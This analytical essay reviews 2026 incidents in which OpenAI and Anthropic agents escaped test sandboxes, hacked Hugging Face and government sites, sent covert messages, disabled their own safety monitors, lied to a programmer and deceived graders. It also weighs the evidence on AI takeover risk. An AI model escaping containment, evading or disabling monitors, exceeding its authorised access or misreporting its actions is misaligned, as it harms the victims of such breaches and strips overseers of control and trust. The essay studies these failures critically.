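Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how good a new research model was at hacking, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards its products have and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped and looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI describes the model behind most of this activity as a prototype that it never meant to release.

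OpenAI had two months of warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a way nobody had intended, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July another alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

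NASA had treated the damaged seals on its shuttle boosters in much the same way, investigating each fault and then continuing to fly. OpenAI also had a simpler problem. Some staff had seen the agents' messages, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about them or understand why they mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

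Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at their agents. They found the connection to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced it on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the connection quickly, but only discovered it a week after the attack had ended.

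OpenAI later found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer in the same test when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is good news for customers but less reassuring about research, where the most capable systems exist first and OpenAI wasn't using these protections. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If one run in 100 had led to an attack, one in 10,000 still would, and a developer may run that many agents in a short time.

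### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, so Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in only some aspects of training.

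The lasting changes may slow development more than the pause did. Before July, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run in which a model could use tools such as a browser. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its more capable models, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power that work needs. If half of a company's computing power goes to work of this kind, monitoring takes roughly another tenth of the total. Scott Alexander estimated that ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years between America and China. If the same holds between companies, losing a tenth would set the company back about 17 to 33 days, which is about a third to two-thirds of its lead if that lead is seven weeks.

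OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof to staff who want an activity to continue. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test had continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, requires strong safeguards for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even during development. On 7 August the company decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached this level in cybersecurity, and began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI applied the rule before it was certain, as a careful developer should.

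However, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that rewrites its rules just as they start to apply could be trying to improve them or avoid them. OpenAI seems to be improving them so far, since the changes it announced in August mostly added requirements, but it could still loosen the rules when they next become inconvenient.

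### Incidents that came to light later

After July, OpenAI searched the records of its models' past activity. On 11 August it discovered that an agent researching public spending on medicines had entered an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation on 18 June and opened public and private files. Australian authorities said that the agent hadn't seen anyone's personal data and the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

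The company therefore took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it. The first delay shows how little it could see of what its agents were doing. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and a government can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts first, but it could have sent a short warning and followed up with the details.

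In September OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about improper activity by its agents. The organisations included the US Census Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. OpenAI said the government data in these cases was public, though some agents had tried to get past websites' protections to reach it. It also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admitted this didn't justify what the agents did.

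The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by late October. This number is hard to interpret, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave no worse.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot while trying to find out who wrote a blog post. OpenAI's monitors flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But Mediafax reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

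Detection time had therefore fallen from days or months to minutes, and the slowest step was now deciding to stop. OpenAI looked further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitors had rated some of these as less serious than it expected. In some cases, reviewers seem to have assumed that if an agent hadn't found the information it was looking for, it hadn't got out. OpenAI revised its procedures and said that it wouldn't resume training the model involved.

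OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, at most 11 days later. It announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before the incident, it had already replaced these models' live internet access during training with a saved copy of the web. Afterwards, it blocked the agent's way out at two independent levels, so that either block would be enough. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI intends to keep the models offline during training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

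To check its repairs, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But Business Standard quotes it as saying that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. Both statements can be true, because the weaknesses may have been hard to exploit, or their use easy to detect. OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses and set aside computing power to keep running such attacks.

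Outsiders had only partly checked this work. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups hadn't verified this. The decision to resume therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement, as the decision to restart hacking tests had in July.

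Days later, on 3 and 6 October, two agents doing internal coding work at OpenAI disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and one of them falsely told a programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company didn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and said "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." Closing off the training environment couldn't have prevented these incidents, since the agents were working outside it. The incidents are also worrying because OpenAI had made monitoring one of its main protections after July.

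### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of the company holding back a model when more time is needed to meet its safety standards. That wording describes a postponement rather than a cancellation.

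This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up expected income over a fault it found itself. But it also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public incident soon after July would have been very damaging. A model that looked perfectly obedient to customers but had dangerous goals would be a harder test, because OpenAI wouldn't have these commercial reasons to hold it back.

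Postponing a release also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. Staff can use an unreleased model to write code or help with research, and OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July and September without any public release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These could make OpenAI stop earlier, if reviewers are willing to reject a case that their colleagues have spent months preparing.

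### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside firm's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

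The earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also pointed to Anthropic's account of Mythos 5. The model had correctly recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

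Mythos 5 mistook a real situation for a test in which an attack was harmless. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. A model can make Mythos 5's mistake without having a secret plan or wanting power. The mistake could be disastrous in a more capable system, and teaching models that they are often in simulations might make it more likely.

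Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another batch, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a hacking test in January, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September and said that further analysis had found no other cases as severe. The outside review was useful even before METR had reached any conclusions, because it made Anthropic organise its records.

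After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then it was ready to resume testing, with new rules for outside testing firms and changes to containment and monitoring. It had assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Like OpenAI, it paused the work most closely connected with the incidents rather than all development.

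In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe. The audits are part of the testing and retraining that Anthropic's researchers had hoped would produce an aligned system in a fairly small number of rounds. The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a task that a model can't solve within the rules. But it says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

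People at Anthropic also made mistakes unrelated to a model's goals. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons weren't running on about 133 million contractor conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

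More cases became public in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and the rest in August. The department didn't process any of them. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found these and similar incidents in late September, told the State Department about the applications on 8 October, and published a report the next day. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it restricted some of its models' internet access during training.

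The White House responded by telling AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional", but it didn't say how it would punish a company that didn't. Later disclosures will therefore be weaker evidence of a company's character, even if they become more frequent.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development months before it disclosed any of these incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties safeguards to a model's abilities. The company had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make its safeguards adequate. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

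In place of the old pledge, Anthropic relies more on publishing regular risk reports and goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy. Outsiders can compare these with what the company later does, and the August report shows that it is willing to publish embarrassing facts. But the company doesn't have to stop if it misses a goal.

The change is defended with the same argument as going ahead in general, which is that pausing could raise the total risk if a less careful rival would take Anthropic's place. A company might also break an unconditional promise under pressure, leaving people who had relied on it worse off than if they had known the real conditions from the start.

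The case against Anthropic's new policy is that it lets the company continue when several companies are close together, which is when the danger is greatest. The median time at the top is about seven weeks, so a company could almost always argue that its lead isn't significant. If Anthropic's two nearest rivals adopted the same rule, none of the three would have to pause while they stayed close together, even if all of them lacked adequate safeguards. In the racing model, a leader that knows its rivals' abilities takes only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic's policy now comes close to making this a rule.

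After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still paused some of its work in the summer and delayed its next model by at least six weeks in the autumn. But the company chose how long these pauses would last and what they would cover, and a binding pledge is most useful when a company no longer wants to keep it.

### Two readings of the same record

The table lists the main cases in the order they began. It shows separately how long each company took to find a problem and how long it took to tell anyone.

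| Case | How the company found it | Delay before it told outsiders | What it stopped | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth breach, January | While collecting records for METR, about seven months later | Less than six weeks | No separate pause reported | New tests before release |
| Anthropic: pledge to pause, February | Not an incident | Not applicable | Nothing | Pausing now depends on its lead |
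| Anthropic: three breaches, from April | Review of old tests, up to three months later | At most a week | Hacking tests; some training environments for several weeks | Rules for outside testers; 150 engineers moved to security |
| Anthropic: visa forms, May and August | In late September | About two weeks | No separate pause reported | Less internet access in training |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | Review of old activity, 54 days later | 30 days | No separate pause reported | Months-long review of past activity |
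| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alarm on 19 July, after the victim's announcement | About a day | Research model; some other training for two weeks | Stronger isolation; wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot, 20 September | Monitors, about 15 minutes later | About a week | The run after 2.5 hours; training of top models until 1 October | Two independent blocks on the way out; continuous attacks by its own agents to find others |
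| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests before release | Press report on 28 September | Planned October release | Safety cases and staged reviews |
| OpenAI: disabled monitors, 3 and 6 October | Not reported | 14 to 17 days after the events | No pause reported | Cause still unknown on 20 October |

Pessimists can point out that the company found out about most of these incidents weeks or months later, and that in the most serious one the victim noticed before the company did. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal system. It resumed training its best models within 11 days of the September incident. After each repair, an agent misbehaved in some other way. The company that had made the best-known promise to pause weakened it less than halfway through the worst year of incidents. These organisations are rich and have safety teams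 and outside reviewers, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect them to handle a superintelligence no better.

Optimists can answer that the companies published much that makes them look bad. They reported incidents that outsiders might never have connected with them, and let METR study what had gone wrong. They gave up weeks of training, some of their computing power and a product launch. OpenAI's fastest detection time fell from days to minutes between July and September. Misaligned systems also failed roughly as Barak predicted, visibly and on a growing scale before they could do irreparable damage, so their developers had a chance to learn.

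Outsiders don't have the facts to judge whether the September restart came too soon. Eleven days is alarmingly short if the repairs were superficial, but it could have been enough if thousands of AI agents found in that time what human experts would have needed months to find. OpenAI's later incidents don't settle the question, because they happened outside the training environment it had repaired.

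### Why the record doesn't settle the matter

Most of the good behaviour in this record came after something went wrong. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, OpenAI could rebuild its damaged systems, and Anthropic could apologise to the State Department. But honest disclosure and a long pause would do no good after a failure that nobody could undo. If a system had needed three hours to copy itself beyond anyone's reach, the September response would have come just in time and the July response more than a week too late.

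Decisions about whether to stop before any harm occurs are more informative, but there are few of them and they conflict. OpenAI let a test continue on 27 June despite an alarm, but in September it withheld a model that had failed its tests. The fault was visible in both cases. The July agents even described their attempts to deceive the test's graders in their written reasoning, according to OpenAI, and the company still didn't act in time. A system that hid its intentions would be harder to catch, and its developer might never face an obvious decision about whether to stop.

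The pessimists' inference has gaps too. OpenAI says the agents behind the July attack were trying to pass a test, parts of which were impossible to pass legitimately, and were not planning to gain lasting power. A stronger system might have different aims, or no harmful ones. The companies might also take far more care with a system they believed could kill everyone. OpenAI says that before July it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and it tightened its controls once that understanding changed. But more care would help only if the developer recognised the dangerous system before it acted, and in 2026 both companies tended to recognise danger afterwards.

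### Professed concern and good intentions

Public statements are weak evidence that a developer is well-intentioned, because a company that cared only about money would also say it cared about safety. Warning that its systems are dangerous can even help it sell them, since the warning implies that they are powerful.

A company's actions are better evidence of good intentions when they harm its interests, but only if it would have avoided that harm had it not cared. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and its investigators had found traces that led to OpenAI. Some of the pauses were also unavoidable, because OpenAI needed time to rebuild systems that its agents had compromised. Anthropic's search of its old tests is stronger evidence, as nobody had publicly accused it of anything. But the search began after OpenAI's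 announcement had raised public concern about such incidents, when discovery by someone else would have been much worse for Anthropic.

Bad results don't prove bad intentions, since mishandling by definition comes from people who meant well. People within a company may also have different motives. Its founders may be sincere, its investors may want revenue, and an engineer on call may want to finish the shift without stopping a colleague's experiment. For the people affected, it matters whether that engineer believes the system could be dangerous, has been told what to look for, and can stop it without asking anyone.

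## What evidence would tell the two views apart

An engineer who spots a dangerous system and has the power to stop it helps only if the company then knows how to repair it, and if a careless rival doesn't build another a month later. Nate Soares's 2022 list of things that have to go right sorts such conditions into three groups:

- The state of the world. Governments mustn't obstruct a careful developer, and the developer must have enough time. That probably means it is years ahead, or that its rivals are cautious too and avoid putting pressure on it.
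- Technical alignment. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The developer's internal dynamics. Staff must recognise warning signs, managers must listen to them, and nobody may leave with the technology.

This list is behind Soares's estimate that misaligned AI is more than 90% likely to cause ruin in our lifetimes.

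### How the risks combine

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of getting each of the three groups right. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.5³, or 12.5%. That is close to Soares's figure, even though no single group looks especially hard to get right.

But the hurdles are correlated, as Soares accepts, because humanity's competence affects all of them. Suppose humanity is competent in half of all possible worlds, with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and incompetent in the other half, with a 10% chance. The overall chance of clearing each hurdle is still 50%. The chance of clearing all three is 72.9% in the competent worlds and 0.1% in the incompetent ones, which averages to 36.5%, almost three times the earlier figure.

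In this example, the chance of success falls back below 10% only if less than about 14% of possible worlds are competent. Soares believes something like this. He writes that listing more problems can't push his estimate of success below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. One critic thought he was wrong to judge that competence by the American response to COVID-19, because the defence department would probably handle a threat from AGI and seems much more capable.

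A measure that clears one hurdle may also make another harder to clear, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of restricting AI tightly enough to prevent theft, but if it does, only a 30% chance of avoiding a power grab by the people in charge. Its chance of avoiding both dangers is then 15%, compared with 25% if the two were independent and it had a 50% chance of avoiding each.

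All these figures assume that everything on the list has to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's safety plan of April 2025 for depending on at least eight conditions, though its author considers the plan the best that any leading AI company has published. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. The essay recommends plans that can succeed in more than one way. One part of Google's plan already can, because it would work if developers could either align the AI that helps with their research or easily spot its misalignment.

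A plan is much more likely to succeed if it has alternatives. If any one of the same three 50% chances is enough, and they are independent, the chance of success is 87.5%, compared with 12.5% when all three are needed. With competent and incompetent worlds as before, it is about 63.5% instead of 36.5%. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of success when one thing working is enough, though it raises it when everything has to work. Soares allows for some alternatives, since a good enough technical solution could make up for poor coordination, but he still thinks many separate things have to go right, while Karnofsky's playbook allows for many more alternatives.

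Soares's list also assumes that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity, as one reader complained. If it would win only 60% of the time, a 12.5% chance of clearing the hurdles would leave a 52.5% chance of ruin, not 87.5%. A defender of the list replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. That is weak evidence about who would win a conflict, because calculators have been better than people at multiplication for decades without posing any danger.

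### What the stated probabilities are about

Karnofsky is almost as scathing as Soares about how humanity is handling AI. When Wiblin asked him in July 2025 how close the world was to a rational response, he scored it near 0 out of 10. Yet according to the summary published with the interview, he puts the odds at roughly 50/50 that things will go well even if humanity stays reckless. He and Soares disagree about how much competence humanity needs to survive, so more evidence of incompetence won't do much to settle the matter.

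Karnofsky explained his side in an earlier essay, *Success without dignity*. He thinks most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" up close, and that a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field studying the danger hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. For example, companies might find it cheap to align AIs of roughly human ability, and those AIs could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help keep them in check.

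He considered three main reasons for thinking this hopeless. AI might advance too quickly for people to supervise it, even human-level AI might develop ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned AIs might do fatal damage even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. Even so, the combined risk could be high. If each were 45% likely, independent of the others and fatal by itself, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.55³, or about 17%.

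In the same 2025 interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky also gave 50/50 odds that, once AIs can match human researchers at improving AI, the next 6 to 12 months will bring as much progress as several earlier years. Such rapid progress would leave less time to prevent a catastrophe, though he wasn't estimating the chance of one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, gives very different estimates of the risk depending on how much time developers have. *AI 2040*, a new scenario from his team at the AI Futures Project, describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under that plan. Under current race conditions, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control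 of AI. As Rodriguez and Cox stress in their summary of the interview, Plan A is a proposal rather than a prediction, and Kokotajlo's team gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

If "more likely than not" means 60% and losing control counts as a total catastrophe, the overall risk is about 58% when Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and 51% when it has a 20% chance. News that a deal was becoming more likely should therefore make Kokotajlo somewhat more hopeful about humanity, but he wouldn't learn from it whether a careful developer could cope without a deal.

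A roadmap by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen is closer to the example group's situation. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and will accept very costly delays to reduce the risk. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". They describe their roadmap as a very rough draft and expect real companies to act much less reasonably than it recommends.

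| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | Over 90% chance of ruin in our lifetimes | Counts only misaligned AI, not misuse |
| Karnofsky, earlier essay | Over 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover | Almost no growth or surprising results in research on the danger |
| Karnofsky, 2025 | Roughly 50% chance that things go well | Humanity stays reckless |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Loss of control more likely than not | Current race conditions |
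| Kokotajlo, 2026 | About 15% chance of total catastrophe | Governments carry out Plan A |
| Greenblatt and Larsen, 2026 | Takeover arguably the most likely outcome | A responsible company leads by 1–12 months |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events in different circumstances. Kokotajlo can be far more hopeful than Soares about a world with ten extra years, yet nearly as worried as Soares about a world without them. Soares and Karnofsky disagree most, since Karnofsky gives even a reckless humanity better odds than Soares gives humanity overall.

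Track records help a little to decide whom to believe. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in forecasting AI during 2025, and that Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* resembles the real 2026. These are good reasons to take their views on the pace of AI seriously, though Greenblatt badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. They give less reason to trust anyone's odds of a catastrophe, because there are no past AI takeovers to test such forecasts against.

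### When an observation counts

An observation favors one view only if it is more likely under that view than under the other. Both sides expect current models to misbehave sometimes, so another incident is weak evidence for either view by itself. How the developer responds to it may be stronger evidence.

Suppose the hopeful view is that a well-intentioned developer with a lead can usually cope, and the pessimistic view is that it usually can't. You start with even odds, then see a developer give up a lot to pause voluntarily. If this was 70% likely on the hopeful view and 40% likely on the pessimistic view, the odds become 7 to 4 in favour of the hopeful view, a probability of about 64%. Next you learn that an outsider was the first to disclose a serious incident. If this was 40% likely on the hopeful view and 70% likely on the pessimistic view, you multiply the odds by 4/7, which makes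 them even again.

These percentages are invented, and people will disagree about them. Yudkowsky and Soares think good motives can't make up for bad methods, so they could reasonably say that the pause was equally likely on either view and therefore shouldn't change their minds.

Evidence about a company's management has limited value if the technical problem is very hard. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of solving alignment and, independently, a 50% chance of clearing each of Soares's other two hurdles. Its chance of success is then 1.25%, and perfecting the developer's internal dynamics raises this only to 2.5%. If the chance of solving alignment is 60%, the same improvement raises success from 15% to 30%. People who are hopeful about alignment should therefore care much more than pessimists about how a developer behaves.

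Counting related observations as if they were independent overstates the evidence. You learn roughly as much about a company from three breaches caused by the same faulty test setup as you do from one. If one such breach favours the pessimists by 7 to 4, it lowers the probability of the hopeful view from 50% to about 36%. Counting all three separately lowers it to about 16%, which is far too pessimistic. Supporters of a company can make the same mistake in the other direction by counting a pause, its announcement and the praise it attracts as three pieces of good news.

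Predictions should be written down in advance, since almost any event can seem unsurprising afterwards. Karnofsky partly did this in *Success without dignity*. He wrote that training would be more dangerous if it rewarded the results of long tasks without step-by-step supervision, and he was reassured that the best models at the time had received very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. By 2026, reinforcement learning was important enough for OpenAI to announce separate pauses in it. By Karnofsky's own standard, one of his reasons for hope is now weaker.

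### Six observations to look for

The following observations would help to separate the two views.

| Observation | If careful developers can cope | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods on stronger models | The methods keep working, or fail gradually and visibly | The methods work until models can hide their goals, then fail without warning |
| Predictions of failure | Safety staff foresee most new faults | Each generation surprises its makers |
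| Discovery of problems | The developer finds them quickly, before outsiders | Victims, users or reviewers find them first |
| Use of a lead | The developer slows down while it is ahead | The developer uses its lead to build a stronger model |
| Costly commitments | The developer keeps them when rivals are close | The developer weakens them before they become costly |
| Outside checks | Outsiders can stop a training run and sometimes do | Outsiders can complain, but the company decides |

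The evidence on methods is slightly encouraging so far. The fixes found by Anthropic's automated researchers also improved models up to 4.7 times as large. A better test would be to choose a method in advance, apply it unchanged to the next three generations of models, and have outsiders count the failures in each. If failures stayed rare while the models became much more capable, the pessimists would have to explain why the method should stop working in the next generation.

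An explanation of why an alignment method works would be stronger evidence than a low failure count. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that, without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, AGIs capable of doing science won't value human survival by default, and developers will soon make them powerful enough to kill everyone. An alignment method that researchers understood well enough to know when it would fail could be such a breakthrough, but nobody has one yet.

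Predictions are easy to test. Before each release, a company's safety staff could list 20 specific faults that the new model might have, give each a probability, and leave the list with an outside reviewer. If the faults they called 80% likely appeared about 80% of the time, and few serious faults were missing from the list, that would show that the staff understand something about their models. Pessimists should make lists too, because the prediction that "something will go wrong" is too vague to score.

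The limited evidence on prediction favours the pessimists. Anthropic admitted that its audits hadn't led it to expect misalignment as severe as the 2026 breaches. Kokotajlo says the attack on Hugging Face combined abilities that people had already seen separately. A good forecaster might therefore have expected something like it, but OpenAI's decision to continue its tests suggests that the people in charge didn't.

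The evidence on who finds problems first is mixed. The victim noticed the most serious breach of 2026 before OpenAI did, while developers found most of the other known cases themselves, often months late. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out problems that companies found and kept secret and problems that everyone missed. A reviewer could get better evidence by secretly arranging 30 harmless but forbidden actions inside a company's systems. If the company's monitors caught 29 of them within minutes and staff stopped each one, the reviewer would learn more about the company's readiness than from another year of voluntary disclosures.

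### Spending a lead and keeping a promise

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap describes how a responsible developer would use its lead. The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as fast, then uses AI to do as much safety work as possible while it keeps building stronger systems. It pauses once its systems are capable enough that they could take over both AI research and safety work if people could trust them. It then uses most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy, and saves some because the AIs will also need time to work safely after they take over this work.

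Greenblatt and Larsen think that in practice companies will go past the sensible stopping point without pausing, and that AIs will gradually take over decisions as people become too slow to follow what is happening. This prediction is useful because outsiders with enough access could see whether companies paused or kept going.

The test may come soon. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which probably required an even larger speedup in research labour, so the company may be near or past the end of the roadmap's preparation stage. Its six-week delay is mildly encouraging, but a developer following the roadmap would use up most of its lead.

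A company could go further and let a rival overtake it in order to devote everything to safety and give its methods to whoever is ahead. The roadmap includes this as a serious option, even though the rival might not use the methods. Such a large sacrifice would be a sign of sincerity, but Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect chief executives to agree to it.

One test of whether developers keep costly commitments favours the pessimists. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause before it had to stop anything to honour the pledge. Karnofsky compares voluntary safety measures to food companies' promises to sell only cage-free eggs. He estimated that companies have kept about 50% of those promises, perhaps more, with campaigners ready to protest against companies that broke them. That is a decent record for a voluntary scheme, but switching to cage-free eggs costs a company much less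 than stopping a training run.

Researchers at Anthropic also committed in 2025 to change course if repeated testing and retraining kept failing, but they haven't yet had to do so. An announcement that they had changed course would be excellent evidence that a developer can act on bad news, which would make Soares more hopeful about that hurdle. It would also be evidence that alignment is very hard, which would make Soares less hopeful about solving it.

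Outside checks on AI companies haven't had a real test, since METR, an outside evaluator, has no known right to stop a training run at Anthropic. Companies could rehearse such a stop before an emergency. An evaluator could order a halt on a date it chose, and everyone could see how long the company took to obey. A halt during a quiet week would prove little, so the evaluator should sometimes choose a week when a rival has just released a better model.

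Plan A includes a much stronger check, under which each country could disable data centres that the other had built since the agreement, either with switches it controlled or because the buildings stood in a third country. Kokotajlo's team thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. If Byrnes is right that a small group could train a human-level system on very little hardware, the remaining 1% could matter a great deal.

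### Evidence that would come too late

The outcome of the first critical try would be the most informative evidence. Suppose the hopeful view gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving it and the pessimistic view gives 10%. If humanity survived, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should then favor the hopeful one by 9 to 1. But the example group must decide whether to go ahead before it knows the outcome, and if the pessimists are right, probably nobody will be left to learn from it.

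An AI's early good behaviour may not help much in telling the two views apart, because a patient misaligned AI would behave well too. Karnofsky told Wiblin that such an AI could wait while people gave it more control and made it more capable. He said this leaves people who worry about alignment in "an almost impossible position".

The same difficulty arises when a developer hands control of AI research to its AIs. Before the handover, people can test whether the AIs do good safety work on problems that people understand. Afterwards, the AIs design their own successors and work too fast for anyone to check everything. The developer would only find out whether its trust was justified by seeing what the successors did.

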